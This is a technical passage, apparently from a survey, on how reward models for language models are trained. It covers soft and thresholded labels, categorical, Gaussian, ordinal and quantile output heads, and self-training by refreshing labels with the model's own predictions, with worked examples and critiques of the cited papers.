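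Another option is to sample more continuations. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) samples between 6 and 32 per step, with more for steps whose success rate is uncertain, and trains with cross-entropy on the share that succeed. It groups continuations by length and model confidence to decide where uncertainty remains, but weights each group by its size, so the final estimate is the overall share of successes. At a true success rate of 0.5, going from 8 to 32 continuations halves the standard error to 0.09.

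The paper argues that labels near 0.5 regularise training by producing weaker gradients, but they do so only when the prediction is already near 0.5. If the model predicts 0.9, a label of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.4, while a label of 1 gives 0.1. A label of 0.5 is also not necessarily uncertain, since a thousand continuations could establish it precisely. The paper's reward model helped a 9-billion-parameter solver reach 76.2% on a set of competition problems, more than the other process reward models in the comparison did. Those models were trained on different data, so the result does not isolate the effect of soft labels. Sampling more continuations also cannot correct for the effect of the solver's ability on the labels.

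### When to keep, threshold or discard a grade

A graded label is worth keeping when it measures what the reward model should predict, such as the share of people who prefer a response. A solver's success rate also qualifies if the reward model will guide that same solver's search for a final answer. An AI judge's probabilities and margins are worth keeping after they are checked against human votes. The loss should then be cross-entropy if the judge sometimes makes large errors, or squared error if its scale is reliable. Preference pairs with labels near 0.5 should also stay in the data, because soft labels teach the model that the gap between the responses is small, whereas hard labels for these pairs would be close to coin flips.

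For a process reward model that has to identify wrong steps, a threshold on the success rate is a better default than the rate itself, which doesn't directly measure whether a step is correct. The threshold should be as low as possible, since Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell as they raised it from 1/8 to 7/8. If a step needed at least five successes out of eight, a correct step that the solver completes half the time would be labeled negative 64% of the time. Dividing by the solver's success rate is the main alternative when no capable judge is available.

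Discarding examples makes sense when they are easy to produce and two different labelling methods disagree. On the 860,000 solutions, the Qwen team's filter kept only about 40% of the data, but training on that subset gave clearly better results on ProcessBench than training on all the continuation labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered hard labels, reached an F1 of 73.5, while the 72-billion-parameter judge used for filtering scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. Agreement among models trained on the same preferences is weaker evidence that a label is correct, because the models can share a mistake.

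## Choosing what the model outputs: one score or a distribution over scores

A reward model usually ends in a linear layer that returns one number. If the training targets are also numbers, such as ratings, a judge's scores or success rates for solution steps, the developer can replace that layer with a categorical head, which gives a probability to each of several score bins. The network produces one raw number, or logit, per bin, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$. If the bins have centres $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the score is the average

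$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\, z_i.$$

Best-of-N selection and policy training use this score like any other. The training loss changes from squared error to the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log \hat p_i$, so the developer needs a rule for turning each target number into a target distribution $q$.

### Three targets for one number

As an example, five bins with centres at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the range from 0 to 1, and a response has a target of $t = 0.55$.

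A one-hot target puts all the probability in the bin that contains the number, here the middle one. Decoding it gives 0.5, and a target of 0.41 would give 0.5 as well.

A two-hot target splits the probability between the two nearest centres, $z_i$ below the number and $z_{i+1}$ above it:

$$q_i = \frac{z_{i+1}-t}{z_{i+1}-z_i}, \qquad q_{i+1} = \frac{t-z_i}{z_{i+1}-z_i}.$$

The nearer centre gets the larger weight. In the example, the centre at 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75 and the centre at 0.7 gets 0.25, so the weighted average is exactly 0.55. The preprint of *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024), the main study of these targets, prints the two weights swapped, which would give 0.65 in this example. This is presumably a misprint, since the same passage describes two-hot as an exact representation of the number.

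HL-Gauss, which Imani and White proposed for ordinary regression in 2018, spreads the number over more bins. It centres a Gaussian curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ on the target and gives each bin the area above it. With bin width $w$ and the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$,

$$q_i \propto \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i + w/2 - t}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i - w/2 - t}{\sigma}\right),$$

scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table uses $\sigma = 0.15$.

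| Target | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Decoded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The wider spread of the HL-Gauss target makes the loss reflect the order of the bins. The loss is lower when misplaced probability falls in a neighbouring bin than when it falls at the far end of the scale, whereas a one-hot target penalises both equally.

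Gaussian targets near the ends of the scale decode inaccurately if the bins stop there. For a target of 1.0, half of the Gaussian lies outside the bins. After the remaining probability is scaled to sum to 1, the top bin has 82% of it and the target decodes to only 0.86. A target of 0 decodes to 0.14 for the same reason. The responses keep their order, but the gaps between their scores shrink near both ends. Adding one bin above 1 raises the decoded value to 0.97, and adding two raises it to 1.00. The bins should extend about three standard deviations beyond the most extreme targets. Two-hot targets only need the outermost bin centres to lie at the ends of the scale.

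### What a wrong rating does

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is $\hat p_i - q_i$, which never exceeds 1 in absolute value, however wide the scale. The predicted score also stays within the range of the bins. A categorical head therefore cannot fail the way regression did when Wang and colleagues started it from a model with scores as low as −35.

Bounded gradients matter less on a scale from 0 to 1, where squared error is bounded too, but the two losses still respond differently to a surprising label. Suppose a rater records 0.1 for a response. A confident model puts 96% of the probability in the top bin and 1% in each of the other four, which gives a score of 0.88. An uncertain model puts 20% in each of the five bins, which gives a score of 0.5. After a small gradient step on the logits with learning rate $\eta$ and a one-hot target, the confident model's score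 falls by $0.026\,\eta$ and the uncertain model's by $0.080\,\eta$. If each model instead had a single output trained with squared error, the confident model's score would fall by $1.56\,\eta$ and the uncertain model's by $0.80\,\eta$.

The contradictory label moves the confident categorical model a third as far as the undecided one. Under squared error, it moves the confident model about twice as far as the undecided one. The categorical model's smaller movement limits the effect of a wrong label, but it also slows correction when the model is wrong. The protection is incomplete because the logits for the top and bottom bins still receive gradients close to 1 in size, which reach the rest of the network.

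With unlimited data, the choice of head does not change the score the model learns. If 80% of raters give a response 0.5 and 20% give it 0.1, the best categorical prediction puts 80% of the probability in the bin for 0.5 and 20% in the bin for 0.1. The mean of that distribution is 0.42, which is also the best prediction under squared error.

The categorical head keeps the two groups of ratings apart, whereas a single output records only their average. This can reveal responses that divide people, but the developer cannot tell from the distribution alone whether the 20% in the minority made a mistake or sincerely disagreed. Using the most probable bin as the score instead of the average would remove the minority's influence in both cases.

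### Noisy and moving targets in games

The claim that classification copes better with noisy and moving targets comes mainly from Farebrother and colleagues, who studied value functions in reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments used Q-learning on Atari video games. The network predicts the total future reward for each possible action, and its training target is

$$\text{reward now} + \gamma \times \text{predicted value of the best next action},$$

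where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A slowly updated copy of the same network makes the prediction on the right. The target is bootstrapped, and it changes whenever the copy's predictions or its choice of best action change.

On 60 games, HL-Gauss clearly outperformed MSE, while two-hot did worse than MSE. Keeping the categorical head but training its decoded score with MSE was no better than using an ordinary single output, so the improvement depends on the cross-entropy loss and does not come from the extra outputs and limited range alone.

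One experiment tested the effect of noise by adding a random number between 0 and $\eta$ to every reward in a fixed dataset, with $\eta$ set to 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0. Performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with MSE as $\eta$ increased. However, this noise raises the average reward by $\eta/2$ at every step, which can raise the value of a long game by up to 50 when the discount factor is 0.99 and $\eta = 1$. Part of the difference between the two losses may therefore come from this large shift in the targets rather than from random error.

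A second test changed the randomness of the games. In the standard setup, the game ignores the agent's new action 25% of the time and repeats the previous one. According to the main text, HL-Gauss outperformed MSE with this randomness, and the two performed about equally without it. The figure caption gives the opposite result, with HL-Gauss ahead only in deterministic games. The text is more likely to be correct, because HL-Gauss outperformed MSE in the main comparison, which used the random version.

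In one of two tests of moving targets, the researchers trained networks to predict a number for each of a fixed set of images, and from time to time raised all the targets by 8, from an initial offset of 0 up to 32. The rising targets imitate those of a value function whose predictions grow as the policy improves. Networks trained with cross-entropy stayed better at fitting the new targets. Preference probabilities and ratings have fixed limits, so refreshed labels would rarely shift a reward model's targets in this way.

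The other test is more informative for reward models. It compared Q-learning with SARSA, whose target uses the next action recorded in the dataset instead of the one the network currently predicts has the highest value. SARSA's target still depends on the network's own predictions, but the policy it evaluates stays fixed. With SARSA, most of HL-Gauss's advantage over MSE disappeared. A developer who trains on a fixed set of ratings should therefore expect less benefit than in the headline results.

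One experiment did find an advantage with fixed targets. Farebrother and colleagues trained networks on 15 billion examples to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, which resembles training a reward model on a teacher's scores. Networks trained with HL-Gauss solved more chess puzzles than those trained with one-hot targets. Farebrother and colleagues did not test MSE because an earlier study with the same setup had found it worse than one-hot.

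### Value functions for language models

*Start Classifying* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that learn to solve problems with PPO. PPO trains a value function, or critic, alongside the policy. For each partial solution, the critic predicts how likely the policy is to reach the right answer. The advantage is the actual outcome, 0 or 1, minus this prediction, and it determines how strongly PPO reinforces or discourages what the policy wrote.

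The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five versions of the critic and otherwise identical settings. The scores are average accuracies on five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Critic's training target | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single number, MSE | 15.88 |
| Two bins, failure and success | 15.50 |
| One-hot | 14.86 |
| Two-hot | 17.55 |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74 |

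HL-Gauss also scored higher than MSE with a smaller model from another generation (17.18 against 15.33), on mathematics with a code interpreter (39.15 against 37.45), and on questions that require web searches (47.13 against 44.91). Its consistent lead is stronger evidence in its favor than the size of any one difference.

The differences between the categorical targets are harder to interpret. Every training target in this setup is exactly 0 or 1, so nearly all of the 101 bins stay empty. One-hot training is then almost the same task as training with two bins, and their scores are close. But two-hot training is also almost the same task. With the bins that the paper lists for HL-Gauss, a two-hot target for a success puts 92% of its weight in one bin and 8% in the next. If the one-hot and two-hot runs also used those bins, the 2.7-point difference between them cannot come from a loss of information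 about the target. It may come from an effect on optimisation or from chance differences between training runs, and the table has no error bars to judge by.

The results for different Gaussian widths raise the same doubt. The average was 18.74 with $\sigma$ at 0.009 (about three quarters of a bin), 17.00 at 0.012, and 16.48 at 0.024. The two wider settings beat MSE but not two-hot. Most of the fall from 18.74 to 17.00 came from one 30-problem competition. Farebrother and colleagues, by contrast, found that a wide range of widths beat two-hot on 13 Atari games. They also found that the best $\sigma$ did not depend on the number of bins, which suggests tuning it in units of the score.

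*Start Classifying* also measured calibration. The researchers took partial solutions from one competition, had the policy complete each one 256 times, and compared the success rate with the critic's prediction. Compared with MSE, HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score by 19.4% and a standard measure of calibration error by 18.4%. The difference was largest on partial solutions with less than a 50% chance of success, where the MSE critic was too optimistic and had a Brier score of 0.296, against 0.121 for HL-Gauss.

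The paper also treats balanced advantages as a sign of a good critic. Late in training, the MSE critic gave failures an average advantage of −0.60 and successes +0.23, while HL-Gauss gave −0.47 and +0.46. But a well-calibrated critic's advantages need not be balanced. If the critic is perfectly calibrated, they average zero over all attempts, so if a third of the attempts succeed, the average advantage should be twice as large in magnitude for successes as for failures. The direct comparison with the 256 completions is better evidence. All these experiments used Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the paper notes that the best range and smoothing width can depend on the task.

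### Does binning distort the average?

In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) object to sorting numbers into bins because a bin label does not record where in the bin the number was. The decoded average can therefore be wrong even with unlimited data, an error they call projection bias. In the five-bin example, a response whose ratings are all 0.55 gets a score of 0.50. In a bootstrapped target, such errors can build up from one update to the next.

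The objection applies fully to one-hot targets. Two-hot targets avoid it because they preserve every number between the outermost bin centres. HL-Gauss nearly avoids it if the Gaussian is wide enough compared with the bins. At $\sigma = 0.15$ the target decodes to 0.549, and the remaining error comes from the edge of the range. At $\sigma = 0.05$, a quarter of the bin width, it decodes to 0.531. With a hundred bins, even the largest one-hot error is 0.005. The bias is also zero when ratings take only a few values and each value has its own bin centre, as with whole-number ratings from 0 to 4.

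Ayoub and colleagues propose a loss that keeps the exact number. Let $\nu_1 < \dots < \nu_K = 1$ be the upper edges of the bins, $\theta_i$ the network's outputs and $b(t)$ the bin that contains the target $t$. The loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\nu_i\theta_i}\Big) - t\,\theta_{b(t)}.$$

It corresponds to a distribution over the points $0, \nu_1, \dots, \nu_K$ with probabilities $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\nu_i\theta_i}$. When the average derivative is zero, $\nu_i p_i$ equals bin $i$'s contribution to the average target, so summing over the bins gives the average target exactly.

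However, the resulting distribution does not represent how the ratings were distributed. For a constant target of 0.55, it puts 92% of the probability on 0.6 and 8% on 0, although nobody gave the response a 0. Two-hot also preserves the average, but it keeps the probability on the bins next to the target. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that a similar change could be made to HL-Gauss, but they did not test it. They experimented with linear models on one simulated task, balancing a pendulum. The new loss beat squared error with a simpler set of input features and performed about as well as squared error with a richer set, but it was sensitive to the number and spacing of the bins.

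Their theory offers a separate reason to prefer cross-entropy. It applies to a learner that predicts the reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, as best-of-N selection does. Suppose 99 of 100 training examples share a common input with a reward of 0.995. The remaining example has a rare input whose true average reward is 0.5, but its single recorded reward happens to be 0. Training must select one of two functions. One is correct, and the other predicts 0 for the rare input and 0.962 for the common one.

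The wrong function has the lower total squared error because its loss is 0.25 lower on the rare example and only 0.11 higher across the 99 common ones. Under cross-entropy, its loss is 0.69 lower on the rare example but 2.35 higher across the common ones, so the correct function has the lower total. Cross-entropy penalizes the difference between 0.995 and 0.962 heavily because 0.962 implies almost eight times the chance of failure. Cross-entropy has this advantage when good responses receive close to the maximum reward, but not when typical rewards are near the middle of the scale.

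### How much carries over to reward models

*Stop Regressing* and *Start Classifying* are both about value functions, and neither includes a reward model trained on preference labels. Ayoub and colleagues also worked with numerical rewards. The evidence is most relevant to reward models that would otherwise be trained with MSE.

The process reward model most similar to the critic in *Start Classifying* is one trained on the success rates of sampled continuations, because both predict the chance of success from a given point. The critic learns from individual outcomes of 0 or 1, so its labels are at least as noisy as the share of successes in eight continuations. The main difference is that the policy changes during PPO, while the solver used to produce a fixed set of step labels does not.

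Regression on ratings or on a teacher's scores is the next closest case. The labels are noisy but usually stay fixed, and Farebrother and colleagues found that most of the gain from HL-Gauss disappeared when the evaluated policy was fixed. If a pipeline rewrites the ratings with the model's own predictions, the targets become more like those of Q-learning, although they can't keep growing because the rating scale is bounded.

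Bradley–Terry training benefits least from predicting a distribution over scores, because it already uses cross-entropy rather than squared error. A preference pair without ratings also has no number to spread over bins.

A direct test would fine-tune one base model on the same ratings with MSE, two-hot and HL-Gauss, repeat each run several times, and then add a known share of wrong ratings. It should report ranking accuracy and the size of the gaps between scores separately, because a badly chosen score range can distort the gaps without changing the ranking.

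### A Gaussian head trained on pairs

A distribution, unlike a single score, can also represent uncertainty about how good a response is. Some reward models are trained to estimate this uncertainty from comparisons alone, but each comparison still has only two possible outcomes, while the model must output more numbers for each response.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give each response a Gaussian distribution of rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their method, PURM, draws a reward for each response, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference and averages over the draws:

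$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{\text{log}}(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_1-\mu_2,\; \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\big),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{log}}$ is the logistic function. The network estimates the average from random samples, and the loss is its negative logarithm.

The probability depends only on the difference between the means and the sum of the variances. We therefore cannot tell from a pair which of its two responses is the uncertain one, or distinguish a small gap from a large, uncertain one. In the earlier pair, annotators recorded a 74% preference. A gap of 1.05 with no variance fits this frequency, and so does a gap of 2.20 with a standard deviation of about 2.1 for each response. If the means are equal, the probability is 50% whatever the variances are.

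Comparing the same responses in more combinations would make their variances easier to estimate. Four responses form six pairs, but the model has seven unknowns for them (three score gaps and four variances). Five responses form ten pairs for nine unknowns. In the usual dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the model has to infer its variance from patterns shared by similar responses. Minimizing the loss raises the variance where the predicted order contradicts the label and lowers it where the two agree. The variance therefore becomes an estimate of how often the model is wrong on such pairs, whether because of flipped labels, disagreement among people or the model's own limitations.

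With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PURM had an accuracy of 84.2% on RewardBench and a log loss of 0.468, compared with 82.9% and 0.492 for plain Bradley–Terry. Averaging five separately trained Bradley–Terry models gave 84.8% and 0.466 but took five times the compute. The lower log losses suggest slightly better probabilities than plain Bradley–Terry's, but they also reflect higher accuracy.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested their uncertainty estimates by reversing a growing share of the training labels. Average uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell again, as it should. But they measure uncertainty by how much the distributions of different responses overlap, and randomly reversing labels also increases overlap by moving the means closer together. With both standard deviations fixed at 1, shrinking the gap between the means from 2.20 to 1.05 raises their overlap measure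 from 0.55 to 0.87. The test therefore does not establish that the variance output reflects label noise.

The estimates were still useful in policy training. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward, which discouraged the policy from writing responses whose scores were uncertain. The policy's best win rate against GPT-4o's responses was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% under plain Bradley–Terry, and the policy kept improving for 960 steps instead of 640. Subtracting the standard deviation worked less well than subtracting the overlap measure.

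### An ordinal head trained on pairs

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a categorical output without needing a numerical target. The language model reads a prompt with grading criteria, and the probabilities that it assigns to the possible ratings form the distribution for a response. (The ordinal loss in *Beyond Binary Preferences* is different. It divides the gap between two single scores into grades of preference.)

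For a chosen response with rating probabilities $p_c$ and a rejected one with $p_r$, the loss is $-\log J$, where

$$J = \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_r(s')$$

is the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. A tie counts as a failure. If both distributions are concentrated on the same rating, $J$ is close to 0 and the loss is very large, even if the two responses really are equally good.

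Moving probability to the next higher rating for the chosen response, or to the next lower rating for the rejected one, never lowers $J$. Hard labels therefore push the chosen response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. As with Bradley–Terry, a single pair does not determine how far apart the two scores should be. However, the rating scale is bounded, so the scores cannot grow without limit, and a wrong label never produces a gradient larger than 1 on any logit.

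Comparisons alone determine the order of the ratings but not what they mean. Suppose again that one response wins 74% of its comparisons with another. The model can fit this by always giving the second response a 5 and giving the first a 9 with probability 0.74 and a 1 otherwise. It can also always give the first response a 5 and give the second a 1 with probability 0.74 and a 9 otherwise. People disagree about the first response in one solution and about the second response in the other. The paper argues that distributions with several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators, but comparisons of this pair would not identify the peaks. They would not determine the absolute level of the ratings either, since 3, 2 and 1 would fit as well as 9, 5 and 1.

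Two other sources of information can set the absolute level of the ratings. Training starts from a pretrained language model that already associates high ratings with good work. The researchers also label some responses as good, normal or bad and train the model to keep each response's probability within the matching part of the scale. This is meant to make the ratings usable as absolute grades, for example to reject everything below a certain level. It hardly changed accuracy, moving the average over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes.

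The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on the benchmarks without the quality labels, and a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model averaged 68.6%. The models differ in base model, size and output, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ordinal head. Accuracy also does not show whether the predicted distributions are calibrated. Responses that the model rates 9 with 60% probability might deserve a 9 much less than 60% of the time.

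### A quantile head needs numbers

A quantile head outputs several cut-off points. If its 90% quantile for a response is 3.5, the model predicts that 90% of ratings will be 3.5 or lower. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train such a head with the pinball loss. For a rating $t$, a predicted quantile $\hat q$ and a level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\tau\max(0,\,t-\hat q) + (1-\tau)\max(0,\,\hat q-t).$$

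At $\tau = 0.9$, a rating one point above the prediction adds 0.9 to the loss, and a rating one point below adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when 90% of the ratings lie below the prediction.

This loss requires a numerical reward $t$ for each response, so the developer needs ratings or scores from a teacher model. Preference pairs alone are not enough, because knowing which response won does not give the value of $t$, and subtracting one response's quantiles from another's does not give the quantiles of the difference between their rewards.

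In return, large errors in those numbers affect the head less, because its gradient depends only on which side of the prediction the rating falls. Pan and colleagues use the median as the score. If 80% of raters give a response 3 and the other 20% wrongly record 0, the median is still 3, while MSE and HL-Gauss learn 2.4. The median is less suitable when the disagreement is real. If 60% of people give response A a 3, the rest give it a 0, and everyone gives response B a 2, then A has the higher median but the lower average, 1.8 against 2. Ayoub and colleagues reject losses that learn the median because choosing actions by their medians usually does not maximise the average reward.

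The quantiles also give an interval for each response, which the method adjusts on held-out ratings using a form of conformal prediction, a technique that guarantees a chosen level of coverage without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose 21 quantiles divide the scale into 20 slices, each of which should contain 5% of the ratings. For each held-out response, the method finds the narrowest block of neighbouring slices that contains the recorded rating, and then chooses the block size that covers 90% of the held-out set. This takes about 18 slices if the quantiles are accurate, and more if they are too close together.

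The 90% coverage guarantee holds on average over new responses that resemble the held-out ones, but not necessarily for any particular kind of response. To guarantee coverage for each kind, Pan and colleagues have to assume that the learned quantiles approach the true ones and that the ratings of each response have a single peak, which excludes a population divided between high and low ratings. The average guarantee also weakens as the policy moves away from the held-out responses, which is when an uncertainty estimate would be most useful. If the held-out ratings contain errors, the interval covers the recorded ratings, not the true quality. Pan and colleagues report better calibration on three public datasets and use the interval's width to reduce the influence of uncertain rewards in policy training.

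### Choosing an output for the labels at hand

A single score with the Bradley–Terry loss remains the default for plain comparisons. A Gaussian head is worth adding if policy training needs to penalize uncertain rewards, but its variance is a signal for ranking doubtful cases, not a measured error rate. An ordinal head makes more sense when some responses also have quality grades and the application needs a cut-off.

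With numerical labels, HL-Gauss is worth comparing with MSE when the labels are noisy, the scale is wide or the targets will change during training. The larger output layer adds almost no computation to a language model. For ratings from 0 to 4 averaged over several annotators, bins of width 0.1 with $\sigma = 0.075$ are a reasonable starting point, and a range from −0.3 to 4.3 leaves enough room at both ends. Before training, the developer should encode a few known ratings, including 0 and 4, and check that they decode to the same values. This takes a few lines of code and catches both swapped two-hot weights and a range that is too narrow.

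## Refreshing labels with the model's own predictions

After a reward model has trained on thousands of comparisons, its predictions can often help identify labels that are probably wrong. In self-training, a developer uses these predictions to replace existing labels or to label new pairs. These pseudo-labels cost almost nothing, but a label that comes only from the model's current prediction for a pair adds no new information about that pair.

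### What a self-made label does to the loss

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the reward gap is $p - q$, so setting the label $q$ to the current prediction $p$ gives $p - p = 0$ for every pair. The loss is still above zero, but the training step changes nothing. Squared error also has a zero gradient when the target is the model's own score.

This holds only if the code treats the label as a constant. If gradients also flow through the label, the loss becomes the entropy of the prediction, whose derivative with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $-\Delta\,p(1-p)$. Each gradient step then moves the gap further from zero. At a gap of 1, the gradient's magnitude is 0.20.

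Rounding the prediction to a hard label has a similar effect. With a label of 1 whenever $p$ is above one half and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-|\Delta|}\big),$$

which pushes the gap further the way it already leans, with a force of $\sigma(-|\Delta|)$. At a gap of 0.2 the push is 0.45, and at a gap of 3 it is 0.05. The model therefore learns most from the pairs it knows least about, and the true preference has no influence on the direction.

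A common precaution is to keep only pseudo-labels above some confidence, such as 0.9. For the model that made them, these labels produce a gradient of at most 0.1 in magnitude with respect to the reward margin, so the filter removes most of the training signal along with the doubtful labels.

Mixing the current prediction with the recorded label $y$ does not help either. For $q = (1-w)\,y + w\,p$, the derivative is

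$$p - q = (1-w)(p - y),$$

which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $1-w$. The model approaches a wrong label more slowly but ends up in the same place.

The useful information in a refreshed label has to come from something other than the model's current prediction. It can come from the original labels or from other examples, because a network that has learned from similar pairs can make a sensible prediction for a pair before it fits that pair's own label. A delayed copy of the model can preserve this earlier prediction. Extra computation, such as taking several votes or running a tournament among many responses, can also produce a better label than a single prediction.

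### Iterative Data Smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* preserves earlier information in the labels themselves. It addresses overfitting to pairs with few comparisons. In its main example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first with the second but only one of the first with the third. The first response should win 73% of the time against either.

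Fitting to a thousand records recovers the gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.07. With a single record, as with any lone hard label, the best-fitting gap is infinite in the recorded direction. The record has a 27% chance of favouring the third response, in which case full training puts that response infinitely far above the best one. Typical preference data are closer to the single-record case, since most responses appear in only one comparison.

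Stopping early limits the damage. The paper shows that after one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A response with one win and no losses gets 1 unit, while one with 731 wins and 269 losses gets 462. But one step leaves the scores far from their true values, so the method is designed to make longer training safe.

After each epoch, it mixes every label with the model's new prediction:

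$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

Here $\beta$ is the update rate, not the strength of the KL penalty. The human judgement is only the starting value, and its weight falls below 3% after three refreshes at the update rate of 0.7 that the researchers used with language models.

Suppose the recorded label is 1 but wrong, the update rate is 0.5, and the model predicts 0.3 because similar pairs have the opposite label. If the prediction stays at 0.3, the label moves to 0.65, 0.475 and 0.39, so it favours the right response after two refreshes. If the model instead memorises the wrong label before the first refresh and keeps predicting 0.95, the label stays above 0.95 and continues to favour the wrong response. In the table, the push is the difference between the label and the prediction.

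| Refreshes | Label, prediction held at 0.3 | Push | Label, prediction held at 0.95 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.963 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.956 | 0.006 |

If the model already predicts a wrong label, refreshing keeps that label and further training reinforces the prediction, so the error becomes permanent. When the model disagrees with a label, refreshing overwrites it just as quickly whether the label was wrong or correct.

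### Why the speed of the refresh matters

Where the scores settle depends on a race between the model and the labels. Consider a pair whose gap no other data affect. Let $\bar y$ be the average label of its records, and let $\kappa$ be the speed at which training moves the gap, which grows with the number of records. In continuous time,

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \kappa\,(\bar y - \sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{d\bar y}{dt} = \beta\,(\sigma(\Delta) - \bar y).$$

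Multiplying the first equation by $\beta/\kappa$ and adding the second gives zero, so $\bar y + \frac{\beta}{\kappa}\Delta$ never changes. If the gap starts at zero, this quantity equals the recorded win share $m$. Training stops when the average label equals the prediction, which gives

$$\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{\beta}{\kappa}\,\Delta = m.$$

The Bradley–Terry loss with an added penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2\kappa}\Delta^2$ has its minimum at exactly this gap. For an isolated pair, refreshing the labels therefore amounts to a penalty on large gaps that is stronger when the pair has fewer records. If $\beta/\kappa$ is 1 for the pair with one record, its gap ends at 0.40 in the recorded direction instead of growing without limit. For the pair with a thousand records, $\beta/\kappa$ is then 0.001 and the gap ends at 0.99, close to the correct value of 1. In a neural network, pairs share parameters,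 so this is only a guide.

The paper proves that the method has only one stationary point, where all gaps are zero, and relies on a well-chosen update rate to get good scores before training reaches it. But the proof assumes that all records of a pair share one label, whereas the algorithm as printed gives each record its own. The algorithm then has many stationary points, including one where the model has memorised the dataset, because the gradient is zero whenever the labels equal the predictions.

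Always mixing in the original label does not keep the reward gap finite. If the target is half the recorded label of 1 and half the latest prediction, the prediction matches the target only when it reaches 1, which requires an infinite gap. If the prediction used in the target is instead frozen at 0.3, the target stays at 0.65 and the best gap is 0.62.

### What the experiments covered

The researchers first simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses. With the plain loss, the error on the true preference probabilities fell and then rose, whereas with refreshed labels it kept falling. They ran this simulation with only one random seed.

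They then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on the HH dialogues. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and drew each label at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Models trained with the plain loss began to overfit after one or two epochs, while those trained with refreshed labels continued to improve. When they trained a policy against the best checkpoint of each reward model, the true reward eventually fell with the plain loss but kept rising with refreshed labels. The paper shows these results as curves without exact numbers.

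The labels in this test contained chance variation but no shared bias, which is the most favourable case for the method. The researchers restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of every epoch, because one round of bad labels could harm the model. This safeguard uses fresh labels from outside the training set, and the experiment does not show that refreshing is stable without it.

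On a second dataset of Reddit summaries, the plain model's accuracy hardly dropped, but policies trained against the two reward models still differed clearly in true reward. Refreshed labels can therefore have an effect that accuracy alone doesn't measure, probably because they mainly change the size of the reward gaps.

### Drift in the level and scale of scores

Scores also have no fixed scale when a model is trained by regression on its own predictions. If the scores and their targets all double, or all rise by 5, a loss of zero stays zero. Small fitting errors can therefore accumulate. If regularisation makes each new model reproduce only 95% of the spread in its targets, ten refreshes reduce the spread to about 60% of its original value. A constant error of +0.1 per refresh would raise every score by 1 point over the same ten refreshes.

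A categorical head can drift too. In the earlier example with five bins that stop at the ends of the scale, a target of 1.0 decodes to 0.86. If the next round uses 0.86 as its target, the result is 0.81. HL-Gauss may help a network follow moving targets, but the network will also follow targets that drift in this way.

One remedy is to normalise the scores. After every refresh, the developer scores a fixed set of reference responses, then shifts and rescales all scores so that the set's mean and standard deviation stay the same. The set must be fixed because normalising each new batch separately would hide real differences in quality between batches. Normalising restores the level and overall scale of the scores, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking or uneven changes in the gaps between scores.

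Freezing the targets for a whole round prevents changes in the model's scores from altering the targets while it trains. Errors can still build up from one round to the next unless real labels correct the scores.

Real comparisons fix the scale of Bradley–Terry scores but not their level, which can differ between prompts. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, show how this can ruin self-training. They study reward models for individual users, each with few labelled comparisons, and add a shared pool of unlabelled single responses. The method needs a cut-off that works across prompts to decide whether a user would like a single response. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are in the right order, but any cut-off between 1 and 100 would accept a rejected response and refuse a preferred one.

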